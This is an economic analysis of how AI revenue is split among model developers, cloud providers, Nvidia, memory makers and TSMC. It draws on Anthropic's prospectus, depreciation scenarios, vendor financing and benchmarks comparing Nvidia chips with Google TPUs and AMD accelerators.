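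Equipment makers such as Cisco and Lucent also profited first from the internet, as telephone companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Many of the telephone companies then went bankrupt, and the cheap capacity they left behind helped Google, Netflix and others build much larger businesses. Personal computers are a counterexample, because Intel's profits from them lasted for decades.

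### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025. Anthropic has since grown even faster, and its revenue in the September quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. The prospectus it filed before going public shows what it spent on computing to earn that revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per $1 of revenue |
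|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | about $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

The table combines figures from Parekh and Sacra's *Anthropic*, and the amount for early 2026 is calculated from the others. Until June, Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than its computing costs, as a developer's revenue must if it is to keep much of that money. Computing costs per dollar of revenue then rose because Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which, according to the prospectus, "currently costs significantly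 more" than computing under long contracts.

If the short-term price was 50 percent higher than the long-contract price, Anthropic would have paid about $3.3 billion for the same computing under long contracts. The shortage would then have moved the $1.7 billion difference, three times Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million, from the developer to its suppliers. The other main cause of the loss was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about 8 percent of revenue.

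OpenAI was much further from a profit in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts, published by the journalist Ed Zitron, that show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. OpenAI's rapid growth increased Microsoft's revenue but left OpenAI with an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for many years, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future services. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent, by value, of $630 billion in computing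 deals.

Because of these fixed commitments, Anthropic gains the most if demand is strong and is the first to lose money if it is weak. Suppose computing costs it $70 billion next year regardless of how much it sells, and other costs take a third of revenue. It would lose about $3 billion on revenue of $100 billion, but make about $37 billion on revenue of $160 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so in this example it has to keep growing quickly to avoid a loss.

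### Google earns from several layers

Google can make money from AI even when a customer prefers another company's model. Its cloud sells Anthropic's Claude, a competitor to Google's own Gemini. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business and has agreed to about $161 billion of leases for TPU systems through Broadcom.

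When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, that company keeps part of the payment. Anthropic records the full sale as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Google and Amazon can therefore receive more of Anthropic's revenue than one would infer from its computing costs alone.

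Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google can also build the model into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. It serves Gemini on its own chips, so Nvidia earns little from most of those requests. People who expect profit to shift away from hardware cite Google as their best example, but its position also supports the case for integration and doesn't show that a company could do well by owning only a model.

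Cloud companies can also share in a developer's success by owning a stake in it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This was about four times the operating profit of Amazon's whole cloud business in the last quarter of 2025. The gain was only on paper, however, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse it.

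### Where $100 goes

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $100 for AI services. At the September quarter's rates, Anthropic spends $58 on computing and $45 on everything else, including $12 for the donation charge, so it loses $3. The $58 covers training and research as well as answering customers' requests.

PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent, which would mean direct costs of about $56 per $100 of revenue. That margin estimate now looks too low, because Anthropic spent only $48 per $100 of revenue on all its computing that quarter, including training.

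Following the $58 further requires several assumptions:

1. All of it goes to a cloud company that uses Nvidia's systems. In reality Anthropic also uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.
2. The equipment costs three times a year's rent, or $174. This is roughly what Nvidia's expected sales of $40 billion per gigawatt imply if customers pay what OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle in 2025, $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts.
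3. The building, cooling and power connection cost another $44 and last 20 years. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, which gives this figure.
4. The equipment is worth nothing after five years, so it costs $35 a year.
5. Electricity costs $3 a year, and staff and repairs another $3.
6. Half of Nvidia's direct costs go to memory makers and a quarter to TSMC. These suppliers have the operating margins that SK Hynix and TSMC reported at the end of 2025.

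| Company | Receives | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | −$3 |
| Cloud company | $58 | $15 |
| Nvidia | $35 | $23 |
| Memory makers | $4 | about $2.50 |
| TSMC | $2 | about $1 |

The amounts received overlap because each company pays the next one from what it receives. On these assumptions, Nvidia keeps more than all the others combined. But if Google's own equipment did the same work for half the price, Google would save about $17 a year and keep about $32 of the $58 instead of $15.

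The $15 also helps explain why Anthropic is taking over part of the cloud companies' work. It will buy the chips for some new data centres itself and have another company run the buildings. It expects this programme, called Anthropic Direct, to replace expensive short-term computing. Anthropic also has a team of about 15 people working on its own chip, according to a report in The Information cited by Sacra. Buying its own equipment also exposes Anthropic to the risk that chips lose value faster than it expects.

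### How fast the chips lose value

The five-year life is the most important assumption in the calculation. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers the equipment, while the cloud company has to recover the cost from later rent.

| Life of the equipment | Equipment cost per year | Cloud company's profit | Nvidia's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $29 | $21 | $19 |
| 5 years | $35 | $15 | $23 |
| 4 years | $44 | $6 | $29 |
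| 3 years | $58 | −$8 | $39 |

Nvidia's profit per $100 rises as the life gets shorter because the profit from the same sale is spread over fewer years. The cloud company's profit is before interest. If it borrowed the whole cost of the data centre at 7 percent and repaid the loan steadily, interest would average about $8 a year, enough to turn its profit into a loss if the life were four years.

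Companies choose the useful life they assign to servers in their accounts, within limits that auditors accept. CoreWeave and Google's parent company, Alphabet, use six years, and Meta uses five and a half. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. That year the investor Michael Burry argued that the true figure was two to three years and that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits. Nvidia replied that customers were still using its older chips heavily.

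Nvidia is probably right that old chips remain useful. In the example, electricity and upkeep cost only $6 a year, so a cloud company would keep the equipment running even if rent fell from $58 to $10, though it would never recover what it paid for the equipment. If rent fell by 10 percent a year, five years of service would bring in $238, against total costs of about $215 before interest. If rent fell by 30 percent a year, those five years would bring in only $161, and the company would lose more than $50. Old equipment that still works can also be worth replacing if it uses scarce power that a better chip could use.

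Rents for older Nvidia chips have risen recently, which suggests that the chips have a long useful life, but those rents were set during a shortage. Fixed contracts give cloud companies better protection. CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from customers who had committed in advance. If the market price of computing drops during such a contract, the developer bears the loss, as long as it can still pay.

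Some cloud companies are much more profitable than others. In the quarter to September 2025, CoreWeave had an operating profit of $52 million on revenue of $1.36 billion, or about 4 percent, and its interest expense was about $311 million. In the following quarter, operating profit was about 35 percent of revenue at Amazon's cloud business and about 30 percent at Google's. Amazon and Google also rent out storage, databases and other services that are hard for a customer to move, and they can pay for many data centres from their own cash. CoreWeave's results suggest that renting out Nvidia's chips may bring little profit by itself.

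### What Apple kept from the iPod and iPhone

Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden broke down the price of Apple's products in much the same way. They started with a list of the parts in one device, estimated what Apple paid for each and multiplied that price by the supplier's gross margin. This gave a rough estimate of how much value each company captured.

Their best-known study examined an iPod that sold for $299 in 2005. Distributors and shops received about $75 and Apple kept about $80, leaving about $144 for parts and assembly. The most expensive part was Toshiba's hard drive, at about $73, of which Toshiba probably kept around $20. The companies that assembled the iPod in China kept only a few dollars.

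A 2011 study by the same researchers found that Apple kept about 58 percent of the price of an iPhone 4. South Korean suppliers kept less than 5 percent, and Chinese workers received less than 2 percent in wages. Comparing the two studies overstates how much Apple's share grew, because the iPod's price includes the shops' share, while the iPhone's is what Apple received from phone companies. Without the shops' share, Apple kept about 36 percent of the iPod's price, which is still far less than its share of the iPhone's.

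The method suits a phone better than an AI service. A phone has a fixed list of parts, and each buyer pays for one set. Thousands of customers share the same accelerator for years, so the result for an AI service depends on how long the chip lasts and how heavily it is used. Gross margin also leaves out research spending, which matters more for developers that train a new model every few months. The $100 example therefore uses operating profit, and Apple's percentages would be lower on that measure.

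Even allowing for these differences, the supplier of the main component keeps the most in the AI example, whereas Apple, which sold the finished iPod, kept more than any of its suppliers. Apple had a brand that buyers wanted and could choose among several makers of most parts. Anthropic has customers who want Claude, but for much of its growth it had to buy scarce computing from suppliers with few rivals. If buyers could switch between accelerator makers as easily as between hard drive makers, the companies selling AI services might keep the largest share, as Apple did with the iPod.

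### Close substitutes and falling prices

Cheaper hardware would not necessarily make developers profitable, because competition could force them to pass the savings on to their customers. Many companies already use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and change the mix after each release. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. A developer in this position has to keep spending on new models to maintain its revenue.

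Anthropic's slower growth in the September quarter shows how quickly an advantage can shrink. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to improvements in OpenAI's models and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer. A lack of computing capacity may have held sales back too. Revenue still grew by 47 percent in three months.

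Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so many cloud companies can sell access to the same model and compete on price. The American company Fireworks, for example, sells access to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Application makers can also adapt an open model to their own product. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model and so relies less on Anthropic and OpenAI.

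Being able to choose among models should help application makers keep more of what users pay, but a model developer can also enter their market. Anthropic introduced a legal product that competed with Spellbook, a company that uses AI to review contracts. Spellbook then moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook could switch suppliers easily, but it still had to compete with Anthropic.

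The cost of a given AI capability is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold each year. In one example, answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At the 13-fold annual rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

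Most of Anthropic's customers did not see their prices fall nearly this fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the June and September quarters, or about 5 percent of the June quarter's revenue. A 13-fold annual fall would cut the price of an unchanged product by 47 percent in three months. Customers largely chose newer, more capable models instead of buying last year's capability at a much lower price.

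Anthropic's prices also suggest that cheaper models can't fully replace the best ones. The company charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Some customers evidently think the better model is worth five times as much per token, at least for difficult work. A developer could earn a good profit from those customers even as older capabilities became almost free.

Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cheapest models sell for less than it costs to serve them and that lenders are covering the difference. If so, lenders are subsidizing users, and prices could rise when the money runs out. But technical progress could make the same prices profitable within a few months.

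### How much users gain

Users may gain far more from AI than the companies that sell it do. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. He compared profits above a normal return with productivity growth across the economy.

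Competition explains why the share is so small. In his estimates, an innovator at first keeps about 7 percent of the gain, and that share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others copy the idea. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the economy still gains the full $100 each year. If a dollar next year is worth 9 percent less than a dollar today, the innovator's share is about 2.2 percent of the total.

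Nvidia's share of the gain from AI is far above this historical average unless AI is already worth trillions of dollars a year. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the October quarter. If that profit, annualized, were 2.2 percent of the gain, AI would be worth about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of the output of the United States. Even at the 7 percent Nordhaus estimated for an innovation's early life, AI would be worth about $3.7 trillion a year. People who expect profit to move away from hardware can take this as a sign that competition has not yet reduced Nvidia's profit. But 2.2 percent is an average over thousands of innovations, and a few companies have always kept much more.

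There is some direct evidence of how much ordinary users benefit. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplying that by about 82 million users and 12 months gives a benefit of about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from US users.

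A few people who name very large amounts can raise such an average, and a one-month loss may be easier to price than a permanent one. The estimate also leaves out what businesses gain when AI makes their employees more productive. Even if the true benefit were only a quarter of the estimate, users would have received more than three times what the companies earned from them. An important reason is that chatbots have free versions. Someone who would pay $20 a month but uses a free version keeps the whole benefit, while the developer pays for the computing.

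### How concentrated each layer is

If concentration determined profit, the most concentrated layers would keep the most money. The latest shares cover slightly different periods and measure different things.

| Layer | Measure | Largest shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Revenue, end of 2025 | TSMC about 70% | about 5,000 |
| HBM | Shipments, mid-2025 | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | about 4,600 |
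| Accelerators | Computing power, end of 2025 | Nvidia over 60% | above 3,600 |
| Cloud | Revenue, end of 2025 | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | about 1,450 |
| Models | Business spending, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | about 2,800 |
| Chatbots | Website visits, January 2026 | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini about 21% | about 4,700 |
| Phone operating systems | Use worldwide | Android about 72%, Apple about 28% | about 6,000 |

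The accelerator share is Epoch AI's estimate and includes chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use. Without those, Nvidia's share is closer to 90 percent and the index is above 8,000. The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group and the chatbot shares from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Google's cloud revenue has since doubled in a year, so its share is probably higher now. The figures for models come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

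Profit is only loosely related to the market concentration shown in this table. The cloud layer has the lowest concentration index, but Amazon keeps about a third of its cloud revenue as operating profit. The chatbot market is highly concentrated, yet OpenAI lost a huge amount of money in 2025. A large market share can also shrink quickly. ChatGPT had about 87 percent of chatbot visits a year before these figures.

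*The AI supply chain* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, attributes the concentration to high fixed costs, economies of scale, rapid technical change and network effects, and in some layers to deliberate steps by dominant companies. It also describes how the largest technology companies can use one layer to strengthen another. A company with a cloud and plenty of data can train a better model, which attracts more users, who supply more data and need more cloud computing.

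In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers of AI models but expected economies of scale to reduce the number of companies. A model that costs $5 billion to train costs $50 per customer if 100 million people use it, but $500 if 10 million do. If rivals catch up within six months, the developer must soon spend much of that money again, which a small company may be unable to afford. Korinek and Vipra worry that one or two developers could come to dominate the market, or that companies controlling chips or clouds could favour their own models.

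Open-weight models work against this tendency because application makers can use them without paying for their training. They may not keep the market open forever, since someone still has to pay to train the next model. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but for now competition among developers seems strong enough to give users much of the benefit.

### When Nvidia finances its customers

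It is harder to tell how AI spending is divided when money also flows from a supplier to its customers. In *vendor financing*, a supplier lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia has provided guarantees for data centres and supported CoreWeave. In November 2025 it also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft on Nvidia systems. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI.

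Such financing can bring demand forward or create new demand. Suppose a developer can afford $2 billion of Nvidia's chips a year for five years. Nvidia invests $8 billion in the developer, which spends $10 billion on chips in the first year.

| Nvidia's sales to the developer | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | $2 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Demand brought forward | $10 billion | none | $10 billion |
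| Demand inflated | $10 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion |

Nobody could tell from Nvidia's first-year sales whether its investment had brought demand forward or inflated it. Sales to the developer would then drop to nothing if the developer had bought five years' worth of chips early, or fall back to $2 billion a year if it had bought extra chips.

Whether Nvidia gains from the extra sales depends on the eventual value of its shares in the developer. At a gross margin of 75 percent, $8 billion of extra chips costs Nvidia $2 billion to supply. Nvidia therefore ends up $6 billion better off if the shares keep their value and $2 billion worse off if they become worthless. In the second case, its accounts would show a $6 billion gross profit on the chips in the first year and an $8 billion loss on the investment later, so the early results would make the deal look much better than it was.

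A guarantee can have a similar effect without Nvidia paying anything at first. If it lowers the interest rate on a customer's $10 billion loan from 12 to 7 percent, the customer saves $500 million in the first year. To the customer this is much like a 5 percent discount, but Nvidia's prices and gross margin stay the same. Nvidia can therefore help a particular buyer while charging everyone the same price. But if the customer fails, Nvidia may have to pay the customer's bills just as the market for computing is weakening.

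Telephone equipment makers took the same risk in the 1990s. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company that used the money to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, that customers paid their bills in about 53 days and that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. It added that its investments in the first nine months of that fiscal year were about 3 percent of revenue.

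Nvidia's investments have since become much larger. Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* reports that its holdings in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, including $65.5 billion mainly in private companies. The total equals about 30 percent of Nvidia's revenue over the previous four quarters. It includes shares in companies such as Intel that are not mainly customers, as well as gains on older investments, so Nvidia did not spend all of it helping buyers. But each dollar it invests or guarantees can help a customer borrow several more.

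The shortage is a better defence of Nvidia's recent sales than the memo. While Nvidia can sell every system it makes, financing one customer's purchase mostly makes another customer wait. It adds little to the number of systems sold, though it can help keep prices high by bringing in another buyer. The danger is greater once supply catches up, because Nvidia could then keep orders growing by financing customers that no one else would.

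### The reported SEC investigation

In November 2026 several news organisations reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The reports rely on unnamed people who know about the inquiry and do not establish which practices the SEC is examining, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*.

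In 2025, Nvidia began assigning sales to countries by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. It is unclear whether the inquiry concerns this change or is connected to Jensen Huang's resignation. Neither report links the inquiry to Nvidia's financing of its customers.

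## How much of Nvidia's margin comes from software and how much from shortage

Profit from a shortage ends when supply catches up, while profit from better performance or customers' difficulty in switching can last for years. Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for equipment that costs it $25 to supply, and a third of the price is due to the scarcity of accelerators. Once they are plentiful, the price falls to about $67. Nvidia's gross margin drops from 75 to about 63 percent, and its gross profit on the same number of chips falls by 44 percent. If scarcity accounts for only a twentieth of the price, gross profit falls by less than 7 percent.

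### The parts of an accelerator's price

Part of an accelerator's price covers the cost of making it. Buyers pay the rest for better performance, to avoid the trouble of switching, or because they can't get enough chips from anyone.

| Part of the price | What outsiders can observe | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | Estimates based on parts and factory prices | Supply contracts are secret |
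| Performance advantage | Benchmarks against rival chips | Results change with the model, speed and software |
| Switching cost | Very little | Companies don't publish their porting bills |
| Shortage premium | Price changes while the chip stays the same | Demand and software change too |

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the best public estimate of the production cost of the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Packaging costs about $1,100, packages that fail add about $1,000, and the processor costs only about $900. The estimate assumes that HBM costs about $15 a gigabyte. At $30, the chip's 192 gigabytes would cost nearly $3,000 more.

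The selling price is less clear. In 2024 Jensen Huang said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, but later said the price would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. That range implies a margin of around 80 percent on the chip. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's actual margin is lower because it sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems. A small buyer can be charged much more. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running models on old GPUs, cites a quote of $600,000 for a server with eight B200s, or $75,000 per GPU including the rest of the server.

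### What a monopolist's margin should reveal

A textbook rule connects a monopolist's margin to how strongly its customers react to price. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A monopolist that can produce as much as it likes earns the most when

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A margin of 75 percent therefore implies an elasticity of 1.33. At that point, raising the price by 1 percent brings in 1 percent more on the units the company still sells. It also loses 1.33 percent of its sales, on which it was earning 75 percent, so the loss is 1 percent of revenue too. The two effects cancel out, and the company has no reason to change its price.

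The rule doesn't fit a company that is short of supply. If Nvidia raised its price by 1 percent and one customer bought fewer chips, another would buy the rest. So we can't infer much from its margin about how customers would react to price if there were no shortage.

The rule can mislead during a shortage, as the earlier example shows, where buyers take 100 minus the price. If an accelerator costs 25 to supply and supply is unlimited, a monopolist charges 62.5, for a margin of 60 percent. Demand then has an elasticity of 1.67, as the rule predicts. If only 30 accelerators are available, the price rises to 70 and the margin to 64 percent. Elasticity is now 2.33, which under the rule would mean a margin of only 43 percent. Anyone who used the rule to work backwards from the 64 percent margin would conclude that buyers were less sensitive to price than they are.

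The shortage in this example raises the price by 12 percent but the margin by only four points. Margins this high change little when prices rise. To increase its margin from 75 to 80 percent, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by 25 percent, so a small change in margin could reflect a large shortage premium.

Accounting gross margin is also only a rough stand-in for the margin in the rule. It uses the average cost of everything a company sold, including write-offs, instead of the cost of the next unit, and it leaves out the cost of the engineers who help a new customer get started. The rule also treats each sale as separate, but *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, points out that chips Nvidia has already sold stay in the market and reduce demand for the next generation.

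### Nvidia's margin before and after 2023

Nvidia's margin rose sharply when the AI boom began, and so did the share of its revenue that came from data centres.

| Fiscal year ended January | Gross margin | Data centres' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 62.3% | 40% |
| 2022 | 64.9% | 39% |
| 2023 | 56.9% | 56% |
| 2024 | 72.7% | 78% |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 88% |
| 2026 | 71.1% | 90% |
| 2027, first nine months | about 75% | 93% |

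Write-downs of unsold stock, much of it for gaming, lowered Nvidia's margin by about seven points in fiscal 2023, and the charge for the H20 chip lowered it by about two points in fiscal 2026. Without these charges, the margin was around 64 percent before the boom and has been 73 to 75 percent since.

A change in what Nvidia sells, rather than shortage, could explain most of that rise of about ten points. Its gaming business had a gross margin of 58.5 percent in the quarter to July 2026, according to S&P Global. If everything Nvidia sold outside data centres in fiscal 2022 earned the same margin, its data-centre products were already earning about 75 percent, long before accelerators ran short. Gaming cards were scarce that year too, so they may have earned more than they do now. If the margin outside data centres was 62 percent, the data-centre margin was about 69 percent. Either way, much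 of today's margin seems to predate the AI shortage.

At the height of the first shortage, in 2023, the price of the H100, the leading Hopper GPU, rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for computing. An estimate cited by TechRadar put the chip's production cost at $3,320, which implies a margin of about 87 percent at the lower price and 92 percent at the higher one. Resellers probably kept some of the increase.

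Nvidia's company-wide gross margin peaked at 78.4 percent in the quarter to April 2024 and fell to 74.6 percent by October. If costs had stayed the same, a price cut of about 15 percent would have produced the same drop. This may be the best evidence in the accounts that the shortage temporarily raised Nvidia's margin. But Nvidia was also preparing to launch Blackwell, whose early production was expensive, so easier supply can't explain the whole drop.

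### Cost per token against Google and AMD

Benchmarks are the usual way to measure a performance advantage. Those below report the cost per million tokens, including both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Each row uses a different model and workload, so only costs within the same row are comparable.

| Test | Nvidia | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit numbers, 100 tokens a second, September 2026 | B200: $0.222 | Google TPU: $0.181 |
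| GLM 5.2 and 5.3, agent work, 100 tokens a second, about November 2026 | B200: $0.029 | AMD MI355X: $0.028 |
| GLM 5.3, agent work, fastest of three speeds | GB300: $0.115 | AMD MI355X: $0.096 |
| MiniMax M3, 200 tokens a second, summer 2026 | B200: $0.130 | AMD MI355X: $0.402 |
| Llama 3.3, 30 tokens a second, older chips at rental prices | H100: $1.06 | AMD MI300X: $2.24; Google TPU: $5.13 |

The first row comes from Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, the first outside test of Google's seventh-generation TPU. Their figures imply that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour to own and run a TPU, compared with $1.73 for a B200. The B200 produced about 17 percent more tokens per hour but cost 43 percent more. If the chip makes up 60 percent of the cost of ownership, as in the earlier example, Nvidia would have to cut its price by about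 30 percent to match the TPU's cost per token. At 20 tokens a second, the price cut would have to be more than half.

Other settings favour Nvidia. This TPU can't calculate directly in 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia still leads when customers accept the slight loss of quality they cause. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks also had an advantage of about 30 percent at medium response times when some GPUs processed prompts and others generated answers. Google splits the work this way internally, but its software for outside customers was not ready. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that a TPU costs Google only $1.03 an hour, so Google has some room to cut its prices.

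AMD's results vary even more. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that, with open-source serving software and at 150 tokens a second, Nvidia's chips produced tokens for as little as a fifth of the cost of AMD's. At that gap, AMD's chips would have cost more per token even if AMD had given them away, because the buyer still has to pay for power and a building. With AMD's own software, its chips beat Nvidia's on the same model in some conditions, but Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that most AI developers avoid that software because it lacks features they need.

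By about November, running GLM at 100 tokens a second cost nearly the same on Nvidia's B200 as on AMD's MI355X, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*. Better software had cut the B200's cost by 53 percent since early October. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, Nvidia's GB300 is slightly cheaper than the MI355X at two speeds and 20 percent more expensive at a third. But at 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows that AMD's chip either costs three times as much as Nvidia's or can't reach that speed.

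*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that one Nvidia GPU, the B300, produced about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second depending on which serving techniques were switched on. Such large swings make it difficult to separate hardware from software. AMD argued in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that its chips often match Nvidia's when both run in the same mode. On paper, AMD's MI355X at least matches Nvidia's B200, with 1.5 times as much high-bandwidth memory, so when the B200 comes out well ahead, most of its lead must come from software and networking.

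Cost per token also depends on chip prices. If the B200 and MI355X cost the same per token, Nvidia's price is in line with AMD's after adjusting for performance, with no obvious premium for lock-in. But both companies could be charging too much because neither can meet demand, and a benchmark comparing their chips wouldn't show this.

The Llama results, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis produced and Aigazine reported, use rental prices instead of the cost of ownership, so they include whatever profit each cloud company adds. None of these comparisons includes Amazon's Trainium chips, although *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) had promised results for Trainium3 later in the year.

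### What renters pay for the same performance

Nvidia's chips cost more than AMD's, and the gap is much wider for renters than for owners. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found that on-demand rent for Nvidia's B200 averaged $7.80 an hour in July 2026, 66 percent more than the $4.71 for AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts a large company's cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour, 15 percent more than the $1.50 for an MI355X.

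Performance explains only part of the gap in rents between Nvidia's B200 and AMD's chip. In Signal65's tests, the B200 was about 16 percent faster on Kimi K2.6, which would justify a rent of $5.48 at AMD's price per token. Speed doesn't explain the other $2.32, or 30 percent of the B200's rent. On GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, AMD's chip was 30 percent faster, so more than half of the B200's rent was unexplained. Signal65 ran its AMD tests on TensorWave, a cloud that specialises in AMD, and used prices from only four providers.

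Small customers who rent by the hour and don't want to rewrite their software would likely pay this kind of premium, but it goes to the cloud company. Nvidia earns only what the cloud company paid for the chip, so lock-in among small renters may raise CoreWeave's profit more than Nvidia's, at least until Nvidia raises its prices.

### What the rents of older chips show

Rising rents for old GPUs are a fairly clean sign of scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The increase makes up 28 percent of the March rent. Coding agents had raised demand, and higher server prices had led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new capacity.

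Even this test is imperfect, because serving software kept improving, and a chip that produces more tokens per hour is worth more to a renter without a shortage too. The index relies on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which is better than advertised prices because most renting happens under private contracts. But SemiAnalysis also arranges some of these rentals, so it is not a neutral observer.

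Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026 and shows that the shortage has not raised all of them.

| GPUs released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The figures are median hourly prices. The newest group's median rose so much partly because cloud companies were barely renting out Blackwell GPUs in October 2024, so the median then covered different chips. The oldest GPUs got 40 percent cheaper during a shortage, presumably because they run today's large models badly. CUDA works on those chips too, so software compatibility alone does not keep a chip valuable.

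### Why Nvidia charges less than it could

Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40 percent and still find buyers. They calculated that a cloud company must rent out a Rubin GPU for at least $4.92 an hour on a five-year contract to earn the return it earns on Blackwell. A customer would pay at most $12.25 an hour, because above that price Blackwell would offer cheaper computing. Nvidia had priced Rubin so that cloud companies could rent it out near the lower figure.

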